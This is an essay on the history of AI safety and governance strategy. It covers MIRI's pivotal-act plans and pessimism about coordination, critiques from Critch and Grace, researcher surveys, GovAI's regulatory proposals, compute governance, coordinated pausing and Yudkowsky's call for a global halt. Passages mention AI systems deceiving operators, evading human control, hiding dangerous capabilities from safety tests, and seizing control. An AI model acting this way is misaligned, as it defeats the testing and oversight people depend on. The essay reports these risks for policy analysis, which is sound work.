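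But a treaty can come before anyone has solved alignment, and can give researchers more time to solve it. A pivotal act requires an AI aligned well enough to perform it, so if alignment research falls behind, the act becomes unavailable just when people most need to stop the race.

Several people suggested gentler acts, such as using an AI to improve public debate. Yudkowsky replied that no act is weak enough for a harmless AI to perform and also strong enough to stop every other project. If people could think of a way to stop the other projects themselves, they wouldn't need the AI. An AI that can find a way they couldn't is already capable of plans they can't fully check. His argument is persuasive if a single act has to stop everyone, but weaker if modest AI systems could make a political solution easier, for instance by helping inspectors verify a treaty.

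### New foundations, kept private

In 2017 MIRI began a second research programme alongside agent foundations. Developers train most modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, and it is hard to tell from the numbers what the system is trying to do. Soares and his colleagues thought AI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align in practice, so they looked for a new foundation that would be transparent from the start.

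MIRI's researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. They didn't expect their methods to beat ordinary machine learning at recognising cats. Good engineers from many backgrounds could do this work, whereas agent foundations had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI spent roughly $1.9 million in 2017 and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, although part of the increase came from moving staff during the pandemic.

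In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One of Soares's worries was that a better understanding of alignment might help other people build more powerful AI. He could not tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, and knowing about it doesn't make computers any faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can.

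Researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Otherwise they avoided any line of thought that might prove dangerous to publish, which could include the most important ones. Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks too. MIRI would get less feedback, find it harder to recruit and collaborate, and perhaps struggle to convince donors that its work was worth supporting. The worry about donors seems to have been exaggerated, since Open Philanthropy alone gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020.

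In December of that year, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the 2017 project had "largely failed". Soares, who wrote this assessment, meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. The work was moving too slowly for a field with limited time. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began looking for something new.

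Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the project badly, the underlying theory was wrong, or the subject was too difficult. If the team made mistakes, another team might succeed with the same approach. If the theory was wrong, researchers with different theories have little reason to be discouraged. If the subject is too difficult to master in the available time, the case for slowing AI down is much stronger. Because MIRI kept most of the work private, outsiders could not easily judge which explanation was right.

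MIRI also remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals. It continued some of its theoretical research, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents and another for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses a reasoner can consider. After its main project failed, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up its views, rather than turning to policy.

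### MIRI's pessimism about coordination

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. It is mostly about the difficulty of alignment, but it also explains why he did not think people could simply decide not to build dangerous AI. GPUs were everywhere, and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. He thought that if the largest developers all held back, dangerous AI would arrive later, but weaker groups would eventually build it unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere.

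He gave no calculation for the two years or the five developers, so the numbers are best read as an illustration. If they are roughly right, a careful company that stops on its own gives the world about two more years. An agreement among the six most capable developers would give it longer, but only until a seventh caught up.

He also thought that some developers would not join even a limited agreement. The heads of some large laboratories, including Facebook's, openly scorned talk of AI safety. He expected the careful laboratories to have trouble stopping too. If a researcher warned that a system might be planning to deceive its operators, managers could reply that the evidence was uncertain and that rivals were close behind.

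In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test many people's hope that an early disaster would persuade governments to act. He argued that the pandemic had been a clear warning about biological risks, and that the world's response still fell short of what a worse pandemic would require. He considered two replies. One was that AI might not need such a demanding response from governments. The other was that governments respond better when more senior officials give them good advice, so people worried about AI could do better by advising at a high enough level.

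Readers on the EA Forum raised the further possibility that few people had really tried. In the discussion of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, one asked whether anyone was building grassroots support for pandemic preparedness. Another knew of nobody doing it very seriously. A third suggested an advocacy network, then found that it had suspended its operations. If hardly anyone was campaigning, the poor response is weaker evidence of what governments would do under well-organised pressure. But the lack of campaigning would show that a disaster that killed millions was not enough to produce that pressure.

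Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had worked at MIRI, wrote in *AI coordination needs clear wins* that people worried about AI had invested heavily in cooperation between the big laboratories but had achieved few large successes. He acknowledged that the laboratories might not yet have had much to coordinate on.

These reasons concern different obstacles, and different evidence would weaken each of them.

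| Reason for pessimism | What it concerns | What would weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and algorithms spread | Enforcement | Dangerous AI needs rare hardware that governments can track |
| Some developers dismiss the danger | Beliefs | Evidence or persuasion changes their minds |
| Managers ignore uncertain warnings because rivals are close | Competition | A rule makes every developer stop after such a warning |
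| Governments responded poorly to COVID-19 | Governments' competence | Governments respond well to a comparable danger |
| Developers get only one attempt at aligning a dangerously capable AI | Difficulty of alignment | Tests on weaker systems turn out to be reliable |

The pandemic is the only item that directly concerns governments' competence. A very competent government could still fail to find every GPU, and a treaty could fail because one state preferred to take the risk. Better-informed officials would help with pessimism about competence, while better inspection methods would help with pessimism about enforcement.

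The last row gives no reason to expect a treaty to fail. Yudkowsky wrote that scientists could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could safely retry after every mistake. If they had a textbook from a century in the future, he wrote, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Alignment is therefore hard mainly because there is a deadline and only one attempt, and a treaty could remove the deadline.

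But the harder alignment is, the longer the treaty would have to last. Yudkowsky believed that alignment is extremely hard and that states can't cooperate for long. If both are true, there is almost no way to succeed. He accepted this, and in 2022 he put humanity's chance of survival close to zero.

By 2022 MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in the small team they had relied on, but they did not yet have confidence in a worldwide political movement. They could no longer decide which of the two deserved more effort just by being pessimistic about treaties, because that depends on which is more likely to succeed, even if both chances are small.

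### Critch's case against planning pivotal acts

Some of the best-known objections to MIRI's strategy came from people in the Bay Area. Andrew Critch was a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked at MIRI. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, an April 2022 LessWrong post, he argued that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can perform one.

If a laboratory's staff intend to shut down every competitor by force as soon as their AI is good enough, other companies and governments have good reason to fear it and may race to finish first. The staff may also find it hard to trust one another, since each knows that their colleagues are willing to take drastic action against outsiders without asking permission.

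In FHI's race model, such a plan would raise enmity, because a team that expects a rival to shut it down by force values that rival's success less. The plan could therefore make the race more dangerous even if nobody carried it out.

Critch also thought its supporters had confused an outcome with a way of reaching it. The world may need to stop people from building dangerous AI, but that doesn't mean one company has to do it alone. For example, a developer could demonstrate the danger and help governments regulate the hardware. Many people and institutions would then share the work and could correct one another's mistakes.

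A commenter in the discussion *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* asked what the team was supposed to do after it melted the GPUs. Every government would regard the team as an enemy. Unless it could defend itself, governments would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and start again in a more hostile world. So the AI would have to be able to defeat every army, and its owners might then have to govern or persuade the countries they had defeated.

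If the commenter is right, a pivotal act avoids negotiations beforehand but creates a much larger political problem afterwards. A defender could reply that burning GPUs is just an example, and that a superhuman AI might find an act that provokes less resistance. Nobody had publicly described such an act, so supporters of the plan were relying on the AI to solve the political problem as well as the technical one.

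### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace of AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022. She was surprised that people who expected AI to kill everyone had given so little thought to not building it. Many of them had treated the idea as hopeless or too extreme to discuss. She pointed out that societies hold back many potentially profitable technologies, including human cloning, some kinds of genetic modification and nuclear power.

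Her examples show that restraint is possible, though none closely resembles a worldwide halt to AI. Nuclear power became expensive as well as unpopular, and one country could give it up without needing others to do the same. Human cloning offers little profit or military advantage. Slowing AI is also easier than stopping it everywhere, so the examples are better evidence for measures that gain a few years than for Yudkowsky's complete halt.

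Grace also questioned whether AI development has to be an arms race. In a typical arms race, a country is safer if it builds more weapons than its rival. Winning a race to build AI isn't much of an advantage if the AI is likely to kill the people who built it.

The race model's payoffs illustrate her point. Suppose two companies both believe that a superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being safe, whoever builds it. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a world without superintelligence at 0.5. If one company breaks an agreement not to build, its expected payoff is 0.1. If both keep the agreement, each gets 0.5, so neither gains by cheating.

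If one company decides that its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, cheating gives it an expected payoff of 0.9, and the agreement collapses. A company may also break the agreement if it is sure that its rival is about to, since with complete enmity a 10 per cent chance of success is better than nothing. The agreement holds only if each company believes that the danger is real and that the other believes it too.

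Research into the difficulty of alignment could therefore support a slowdown by changing what developers believe, but only if the evidence persuades the most optimistic developer capable of finishing. MIRI's plan largely left out this connection.

Grace was still making the argument more than three years later. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she asked what was so difficult about coordinating when four of the people apparently caught in the race were warning of a huge and imminent danger.

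### Christiano and slower takeoff

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, expected AI to advance more gradually than Yudkowsky did. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even a four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, which is closer to normal, the economy takes about 23 years to double.

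In the discussion below *AGI Ruin*, one commenter explained how such a view changes the strategy. Many weaker systems would appear before dangerous AI, and no project would have a vast lead. Early systems would sometimes be misaligned and cause smaller disasters, which would show people what was going wrong. Developers would then need to oversee their systems better, share good practice and keep careful projects ahead of careless ones, so that many people would gradually do the work of a pivotal act.

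The commenter attributed much the same view to Richard Ngo, an OpenAI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky. Another commenter suggested that people who agree on the speed of takeoff don't disagree much about what to do.

That is probably too simple, because Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how hard alignment is. *AGI Ruin* predicts that methods that work on weak systems will fail on strong ones, in which case a gradual takeoff would not help much. Even after a series of smaller accidents, researchers would have to work out what the accidents meant for the next system.

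A slower takeoff strengthened the case for institutions, but Christiano himself concentrated on alignment rather than governance. He believed that researchers could make progress on alignment with ordinary machine-learning systems.

### Two surveys of researchers

Two surveys published in 2021 asked people in the field about the danger from AI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organisations including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and FHI. Forty-four of them, about 38 per cent, replied.

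| How likely is it that the future will lose much of its potential value because | Median answer | Mean answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research? | 20% | 30% |
| AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended? | 30% | 40% |

The respondents thought that alignment research mattered a great deal. But Bensinger did not ask about a failure to do enough governance work, so the answers can't show which they considered more important. They gave higher estimates on the second question, possibly because developers could have a good safety method and fail to use it, a failure that better institutions might prevent. Some respondents may also have thought that no feasible amount of research would be enough.

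Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 AI safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 (56 per cent) replied. They asked how likely various kinds of catastrophe were, including war, deliberate misuse and a single superintelligent system taking control. Two other scenarios were based on Christiano's writing. In one, people gradually lose control as AI systems pursue poor measures of what people want. In the other, people lose control more suddenly as many systems seek influence for themselves.

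The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and many were very uncertain about their own answers. The single superintelligence that MIRI had planned for was one serious possibility among several. If their views were representative, the field had good reason to support several kinds of work, because a method for aligning one system would do little to prevent a war or stop someone from misusing that system.

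Neither survey establishes a split between Oxford and the Bay Area. The 44 replies were spread over several organisations, so answers from a few of the people who chose not to respond could have changed any comparison between offices. The results also do not show that technical and governance researchers formed opposing camps, because both surveys asked mainly about risks and not about what colleagues should work on.

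Some researchers in Oxford also worked directly with MIRI or on its problems. Armstrong was a research associate of MIRI in 2020 while working at FHI. In a guide for people seeking research grants, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) thanked a MIRIxOxford workshop for analysing and extending MIRI's technical agenda.

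## 2021–2024: GovAI leaves the university and turns to regulation

GovAI became independent because its director, Dafoe, took a job at DeepMind. He had the chance of a senior role there in 2021, but the university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his university appointment. Its staff had already considered setting up a non-profit, which would involve much less administration, and most of GovAI's wider network worked outside Oxford anyway.

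The new organisation stayed in Oxford, in the same building as FHI. Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, became acting director and later director. Dafoe stayed on as president and advised GovAI while he led DeepMind's work on long-term AI strategy and governance. By May 2024, a month after FHI closed, GovAI had a team of 25.

### Where the researchers went

Dafoe had expected most of the value of governance research to come from training people who could later advise on important decisions. After GovAI left Oxford, training became a large part of its work. In 2023 it gave three-month fellowships to 24 people, twice as many as the year before. Most of them were early in their careers or new to the field.

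Some of GovAI's staff left for AI companies. According to GovAI, Anne le Roux, who helped set up the independent organisation, joined Anthropic in early 2023 as chief of staff to its president. Emma Bluemke, who built up the fellowships, later joined Anthropic too. Joslyn Barnhart, who was GovAI's applied research lead in its first months of independence, was at Google DeepMind by July 2023. Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on the windfall clause, and Jade Leung, another GovAI affiliate, were at OpenAI by then.

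Lennart Heim came to GovAI as a fellow with little experience in the field. Within about two years he had become one of the best-known researchers on compute governance, and he left to lead a technical governance team at RAND, an American policy research organisation.

Other fellows took jobs in government, including at the UK AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023. GovAI did not name them, so its people are easier to trace into companies than into government. The moves put GovAI's people close to important decisions, as Dafoe had hoped, but they do not show that those decisions improved as a result.

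### From questions to rules

Dafoe's 2018 agenda mostly set out questions for other people to study. By 2021, GovAI had begun to offer more concrete advice, partly because the field had matured and partly because governments wanted to regulate AI. Demand for such advice grew suddenly in 2023. Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's annual report that governments and companies felt pressure to act but were unsure what to do, and that concrete proposals were in short supply.

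Researchers' writing about safety testing shows the change. In 2018 Dafoe asked how much safety a developer gains from having more time to evaluate a system. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) instead lists what a government could require of developers, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and estimating how likely and severe the main risks are.

The most detailed early proposal was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, and his coauthors wanted governments to regulate "frontier" models, which they defined as highly capable, general-purpose models that might be able to cause severe harm. A model would count if it could, for example, help an untrained person make a biological weapon, or evade human control by deceiving people.

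Many existing and proposed rules applied to AI in particular settings, such as policing or power grids. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why such rules would miss some of the danger:

- Unexpected capabilities: developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and may not find out by testing it. Users of one released model discovered that it solved problems much better if they told it to reason step by step.
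- Deployment safety: developers can't reliably prevent people from misusing a model after release. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around this.
- Proliferation: copying a model is far cheaper than creating one. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only to researchers who applied. Within a week people had posted them on several websites.

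They wanted a regulatory system with three parts. Experts from companies, universities and civil society would write safety standards and keep revising them. Regulators would learn what developers were doing through compulsory reports, audits and whistleblower protections. Governments would need a way to enforce the standards, since the group doubted that voluntary promises would be enough.

Under the proposed standards, developers would assess each model's risks, let outside experts check the results, and repeat the assessment after release. The results would determine what developers could do with the model.

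| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology | Release it without special restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that can summarise scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new ideas | Watch closely for new dangers, perhaps for a year, and keep the weights from high-risk groups |
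| Severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Check who the users are, forbid some uses and monitor the rest |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably control | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it off the market, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

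This proposal weakens the claim that governance has to wait for alignment, because a regulator can forbid a company from releasing a model that fails a test even if nobody knows how to build one that would pass.

The regulator needs a test that works, but Anderljung and colleagues wrote that tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage and that measuring how well people can control a model was still an open research problem. They also worried that a model might behave differently in tests than in use, which Dafoe had identified in 2018 as a problem for safety testing. They expected future standards to be stricter and to include a duty to use the best available alignment techniques. That duty would protect people only if the best techniques were good enough, which governance researchers can't settle by themselves.

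### Licensing

Licensing requires a company to get permission first, as airlines and drug manufacturers do, whereas fines and public criticism come after a company has broken a rule. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for developing frontier models as well as for releasing them.

A licence required only for release could come too late, because someone might steal the model or the company might use it internally before then. There are precedents for controlling development. In the United States, people need a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs must register with the government and accept inspections.

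The group thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures seemed inadequate. They did not recommend it for the models of 2023. They also wanted governments to invest in standards, testing methods and expert staff before relying on strict enforcement. Badly designed rules could slow research on making AI reliable and safe.

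A licensing law also needs a way to identify a frontier model before its developer trains it. One option was to cover any foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers can estimate this number in advance, and anyone who can afford so much computing can probably afford to comply. But better algorithms let developers achieve the same performance with fewer calculations, so the models left unregulated by a fixed threshold would become more dangerous over time.

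### Why governments can control chips

Regulating models by the number of calculations works only if governments can find out who is doing the calculating. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why this is possible. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models almost for free, but chips are physical objects, and four properties make them easier to govern:

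- Detectability: training an advanced model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.
- Excludability: a seller can refuse to supply a chip, and a cloud company can refuse to rent one out. It is much harder to keep people from using an algorithm once it has become public.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure how much computing they provide.
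- Concentrated supply: a small number of companies dominate several steps of production, including chip design and the machines that print the circuits, so a government has few companies to regulate.

These properties could let governments see more of what developers are doing, influence who gets to build AI, and enforce rules. For example, governments could keep an international register of AI chips, or give several parties joint control over a risky training run so that none could start it alone. Sastry and colleagues presented these ideas as illustrations and disagreed considerably among themselves about which, if any, were desirable.

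GPUs are everywhere, as Yudkowsky had objected, but few people own thousands of the best ones connected in one place. If dangerous AI needs such a cluster, a government doesn't have to find every chip.

It is uncertain how long this will remain true. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million two years later and $1 million after four. Controls on the largest clusters would then delay most people's access to a given capability by only a few years. That delay could still be valuable if alignment researchers or people building defences used it well.

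Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this limit and several others. Some small, specialised models may be dangerous despite needing little computing. Countries cut off from chips have reason to smuggle them or make their own. Monitoring can expose personal data and commercial secrets, and whoever controls the chips could gain too much power. They therefore recommended exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, developing ways to monitor chips without reading private data, and regularly revising the list of controlled technologies. They also recommended limiting chip controls to risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

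### Proposals for international institutions

A national law can't stop a company abroad from building or selling a dangerous model. Ho and colleagues, including Dafoe, examined four bodies that could work across borders.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Precedent | Main difficulties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Help experts agree on the risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
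| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps check that they comply | The UN's civil aviation body; the International Atomic Energy Agency | Standards take too long; states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Could spread dangerous technology; access alone may not help |
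| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers and computing together for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies may withhold their models; researchers may be more useful inside companies |

The commission would have much less research to draw on than the climate panel, whose recent assessment used 14,000 scientific papers. The governance organisation resembles the bodies Dafoe had described in 2018, but Ho and colleagues said more about why a state would join. Members might get access to advanced AI or to computing that other countries couldn't have.

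The AI Safety Project is an institution for technical research, including alignment research, so a donor who puts alignment first could support it without changing their priorities. Karnofsky had argued in 2013 that the problem needed a large academic field, and governments could pay for a far larger one than MIRI could.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues set out a detailed plan for an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of individual companies or projects. To be certified, a country would have to meet international standards for overseeing AI. Other states could ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country.

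A car manufacturer might use AI from an uncertified country to design its engines. Under a strict ban, it couldn't sell those cars in states that enforce the rule, so it would have reason to change its supplier or press for certification. States already have a similar threat in civil aviation, where they can close their airspace to flights from countries that don't meet the international standard.

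The import ban works best against countries that want to export. A government that wants AI for its army may accept lost trade, and the proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI* excludes military systems. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether someone had used a forbidden model to design an engine. Still, the proposal requires less trust than a treaty on military AI, because inspectors would not need to see a rival's weapons programme.

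### Coordinated pausing

If a company finds a dangerous capability in its own model and stops, it may only lose its lead to rivals that continue. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way around this in *Coordinated Pausing*, which GovAI lists among its research for 2023. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
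3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safety measures in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme differs from the international halt that MIRI began to advocate in the same year, because nobody has to stop until a test finds a dangerous ability. Companies that doubt AI is dangerous might sign up because they would expect the tests to find nothing. But a company that fears a pause has reason to test badly, so someone independent should run or at least check the tests. If the first dangerous model can hide its abilities, the tests may miss them and the pause may never begin.

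### The 2023 survey of experts

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what companies trying to build AGI should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023 they invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements, each recommending a practice, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

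On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6 per cent disagreed. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, and let outsiders audit their models. Ninety-three per cent thought that a company should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The least popular statement, with an average score of 0.4, was that companies should notify one another before releasing a powerful model. This is a difficulty for coordinated pausing, which depends on companies sharing test results, though respondents may have been thinking of ordinary releases.

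People at AI companies were more favourable to the practices overall than academics or people in civil society. They seemed less keen on two measures that would restrict them most:

| Average score | AI companies | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All practices | 1.54 | 1.16 (academia), 1.36 (civil society) |
| Pause if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Notify the government before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 (academia), 1.0 (civil society) |

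The differences between groups were statistically significant only when all practices were taken together. The groups were small, with 25 company respondents and 13 in each of the other two, so the apparent reluctance about pausing and notification could be due to chance.

Schuett and colleagues thought the abstract wording probably raised agreement. People can easily support "third-party audits" without agreeing on who the auditors should be or whether they can block a release. The sample also favoured experts the GovAI team already knew. The survey is good evidence that this small field agreed on a list of basic measures, but respondents did not have to say whether governance deserved more effort than alignment.

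### What GovAI changed in government

In 2023 Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit and founded its AI Safety Institute, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and the European Union was close to passing its AI Act. Garfinkel wrote that GovAI had in many ways been preparing for this moment for years.

Most of the evidence about GovAI's influence comes from GovAI itself, which has reason to describe its work favourably. Some of what it reported is easy to check, but it is much harder to know what governments would have done without GovAI.

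| Government action | What GovAI's people did | What is unproven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK summit and AI Safety Institute | Wrote memos, lent staff to the responsible ministry and spoke at the summit; former fellows joined the institute | That the institute would otherwise have been different |
| US executive order | Sent advice to federal agencies; witnesses before Congress cited *Frontier AI Regulation* | That the order's drafters took any rule from GovAI |
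| EU AI Act | Published a report on releasing model weights that, by GovAI's account, came up in the final negotiations | That the report changed the text |

The link with Britain is the strongest, because staff worked inside the ministry while it was making policy. Showing which advice officials took would still require comparing the memos with later decisions.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in US Senate testimony in July 2023, before the order appeared. But Bengio also coauthored Ho and colleagues' paper, published that month, so his citation is weak evidence that the proposal had spread beyond the people who developed it.

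The executive order also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested three months earlier. The match may reflect their influence, but they had relied on someone else's estimate of what would exceed every existing model, and officials could have used the same estimate. The EU chose a threshold ten times lower.

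Another of GovAI's examples is weaker. Janet Egan and Heim had proposed that companies renting out computing power check their customers' identities, and GovAI reported that the American government was now exploring such measures. But the government document it linked to dates from January 2021, about two years before the period the annual report covers. The government was already considering the idea, though Egan and Heim may have helped officials develop it.

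### Closeness to AI companies

When GovAI announced that it would leave Oxford, one reader objected that if a DeepMind employee helped to lead GovAI, its researchers might avoid proposals that would hurt Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, whose share price can fall if governments regulate AI. GovAI's staff replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions, and the new organisation said it did not accept money from private companies.

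These rules help when someone has to decide something, such as whether to publish a ranking of companies, but they do less about proposals that nobody thinks of making. Eight of the 24 people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research group, Cohere For AI. The paper discusses many ways to make frontier development safer but does not propose ending it.

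Company staff can also improve such a paper, because they know which tests are feasible and where a rule would be easy to evade. *Frontier AI Regulation* includes measures that would be costly for their employers, such as licences and the possible deletion of a finished model. Sastry and colleagues, five of whom worked at OpenAI, wrote that one possible use of compute governance was to change the overall pace of AI progress.

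In 2017, while he was still at the university, Dafoe called stopping AI development politically infeasible, so his later job at DeepMind can't have caused that view. This also counts against the idea that company ties explain the absence of a halt. But companies may prefer to hire governance researchers who already think this way, and those researchers then have better information and more influence than people who want to stop AI development.

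### Whether licensing protects the largest companies

Large companies can more easily afford the cost of obtaining a licence. If tests and paperwork cost $5 million, they add 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million model but double the cost of a $5 million one. A company that already has a licence may welcome strict rules because they keep competitors out. The company can also influence the regulator, which needs its technical knowledge.

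Anderljung and colleagues raised these dangers themselves. They suggested exempting models below a high threshold, helping smaller developers with the costs, and giving authorities the power to prevent abuses of market dominance. They said governments could limit companies' influence over regulators by consulting independent experts and making officials wait before taking industry jobs. They also thought small companies might benefit, since they could build products on frontier models that others had already made safe.

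In FHI's race model, fewer competitors usually means a lower risk of disaster, so someone worried mainly about misaligned AI might accept some concentration in the industry. But Dafoe also feared governments and companies with too much power, and a state could more easily control all the developers if only a few were licensed.

The exemption for small developers may also be hard to maintain. If regulators lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, the rules will cover the smaller companies that the exemption was supposed to protect.

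## 2023–2024: MIRI turns to an international halt

In February 2023, two months after Grace published her case for slowing down AI, Yudkowsky still doubted that anyone could stop it. He told the hosts of Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency, that he could see no hopeful outcome unless he was wrong about something in a way that made alignment easier (Bankless, *Full Transcript*). He was on sabbatical at the time because he felt burned out.

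One of the hosts asked why countries couldn't agree to be careful, since they had so far avoided destroying the world with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that AI was much harder to control. He asked them to imagine that people could make a nuclear weapon by piling up enough laundry detergent, and that smaller piles produced gold. If scientists could calculate how large a pile would destroy the world, they might persuade politicians to control detergent everywhere. But nobody can calculate the threshold for AI, he said, and developers profit by moving closer to it. He could not see how the world would reach a ban that included North Korea.

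He also doubted that educating the public would help much. He thought perhaps a tenth of people could understand the danger, but he didn't know what they would then do about it. When a host asked where a worried young person should work, he mostly suggested technical problems, such as finding flaws in AI systems.

### The TIME article

On 29 March 2023 TIME magazine published an article in which Yudkowsky asked for the ban he had thought unreachable a month earlier. FLI had just released an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing, but he didn't sign because the letter asked for too little. In TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years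 or more. He called for the following measures:

- All countries stop new large training runs indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
- They shut down the large clusters of GPUs on which developers train the most powerful systems.
- They limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the limit as algorithms improve.
- They track every GPU sold and agree at once on measures to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad.
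- If a country outside the agreement builds a large cluster, the others are willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Yudkowsky would have liked to exempt AIs trained only to solve problems in biology, but he was ready to drop this exception if it complicated the ban.

A halt becomes harder to enforce over time because the limit on computing power has to fall as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues cited a rate of improvement of tenfold every two years. At that rate, a limit that started at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the threshold in the American executive order, would have to fall to 10<sup>21</sup> after ten years to keep the same capability out of reach. A single chip that performs 100 trillion calculations a second could do that many in about four months. Progress might slow if nobody could test new algorithms on large systems, but a halt lasting decades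 would probably also have to restrict research into algorithms.

The proposal for airstrikes drew the most criticism, and some readers thought Yudkowsky was calling for nuclear attacks. Two days later he explained that he meant destroying the data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted states to announce in advance what they would attack, because a rival that expects them to back down may start a war by mistake.

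He also argued that every law ultimately depends on force, and that force under a law or treaty differs from ordinary violence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a LessWrong essay, makes a similar distinction, arguing that people in a well-run state can predict when the government will use force and avoid it.

This answers the complaint that any call for enforcement is a call for violence, but it doesn't fully justify attacking a country that never signed the treaty. In the EA Forum discussion of the article, one commenter saw the proposal for pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers, as a reason to take warnings about naive utilitarianism seriously, by which they meant doing extreme things because the expected result seems good enough. Yudkowsky conceded that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, and that such a strike would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981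 attack on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen if the target were Russia.

The threat of force also means that a halt does not need every country's consent. In 2008 Yudkowsky had classed a worldwide halt as a unanimous strategy, which he considered impossible. In 2023 he still thought a plan would be hopeless if every country had to join voluntarily. A coalition willing to attack data centres elsewhere needs only enough members to enforce the ban on everyone else, but it accepts a greater risk of war.

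Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to adopt his proposal, and wrote that he expected everyone to die. He did have a "tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the AI industry, on first hearing about the danger, tended to say that maybe nobody should build the technology.

### A wider audience

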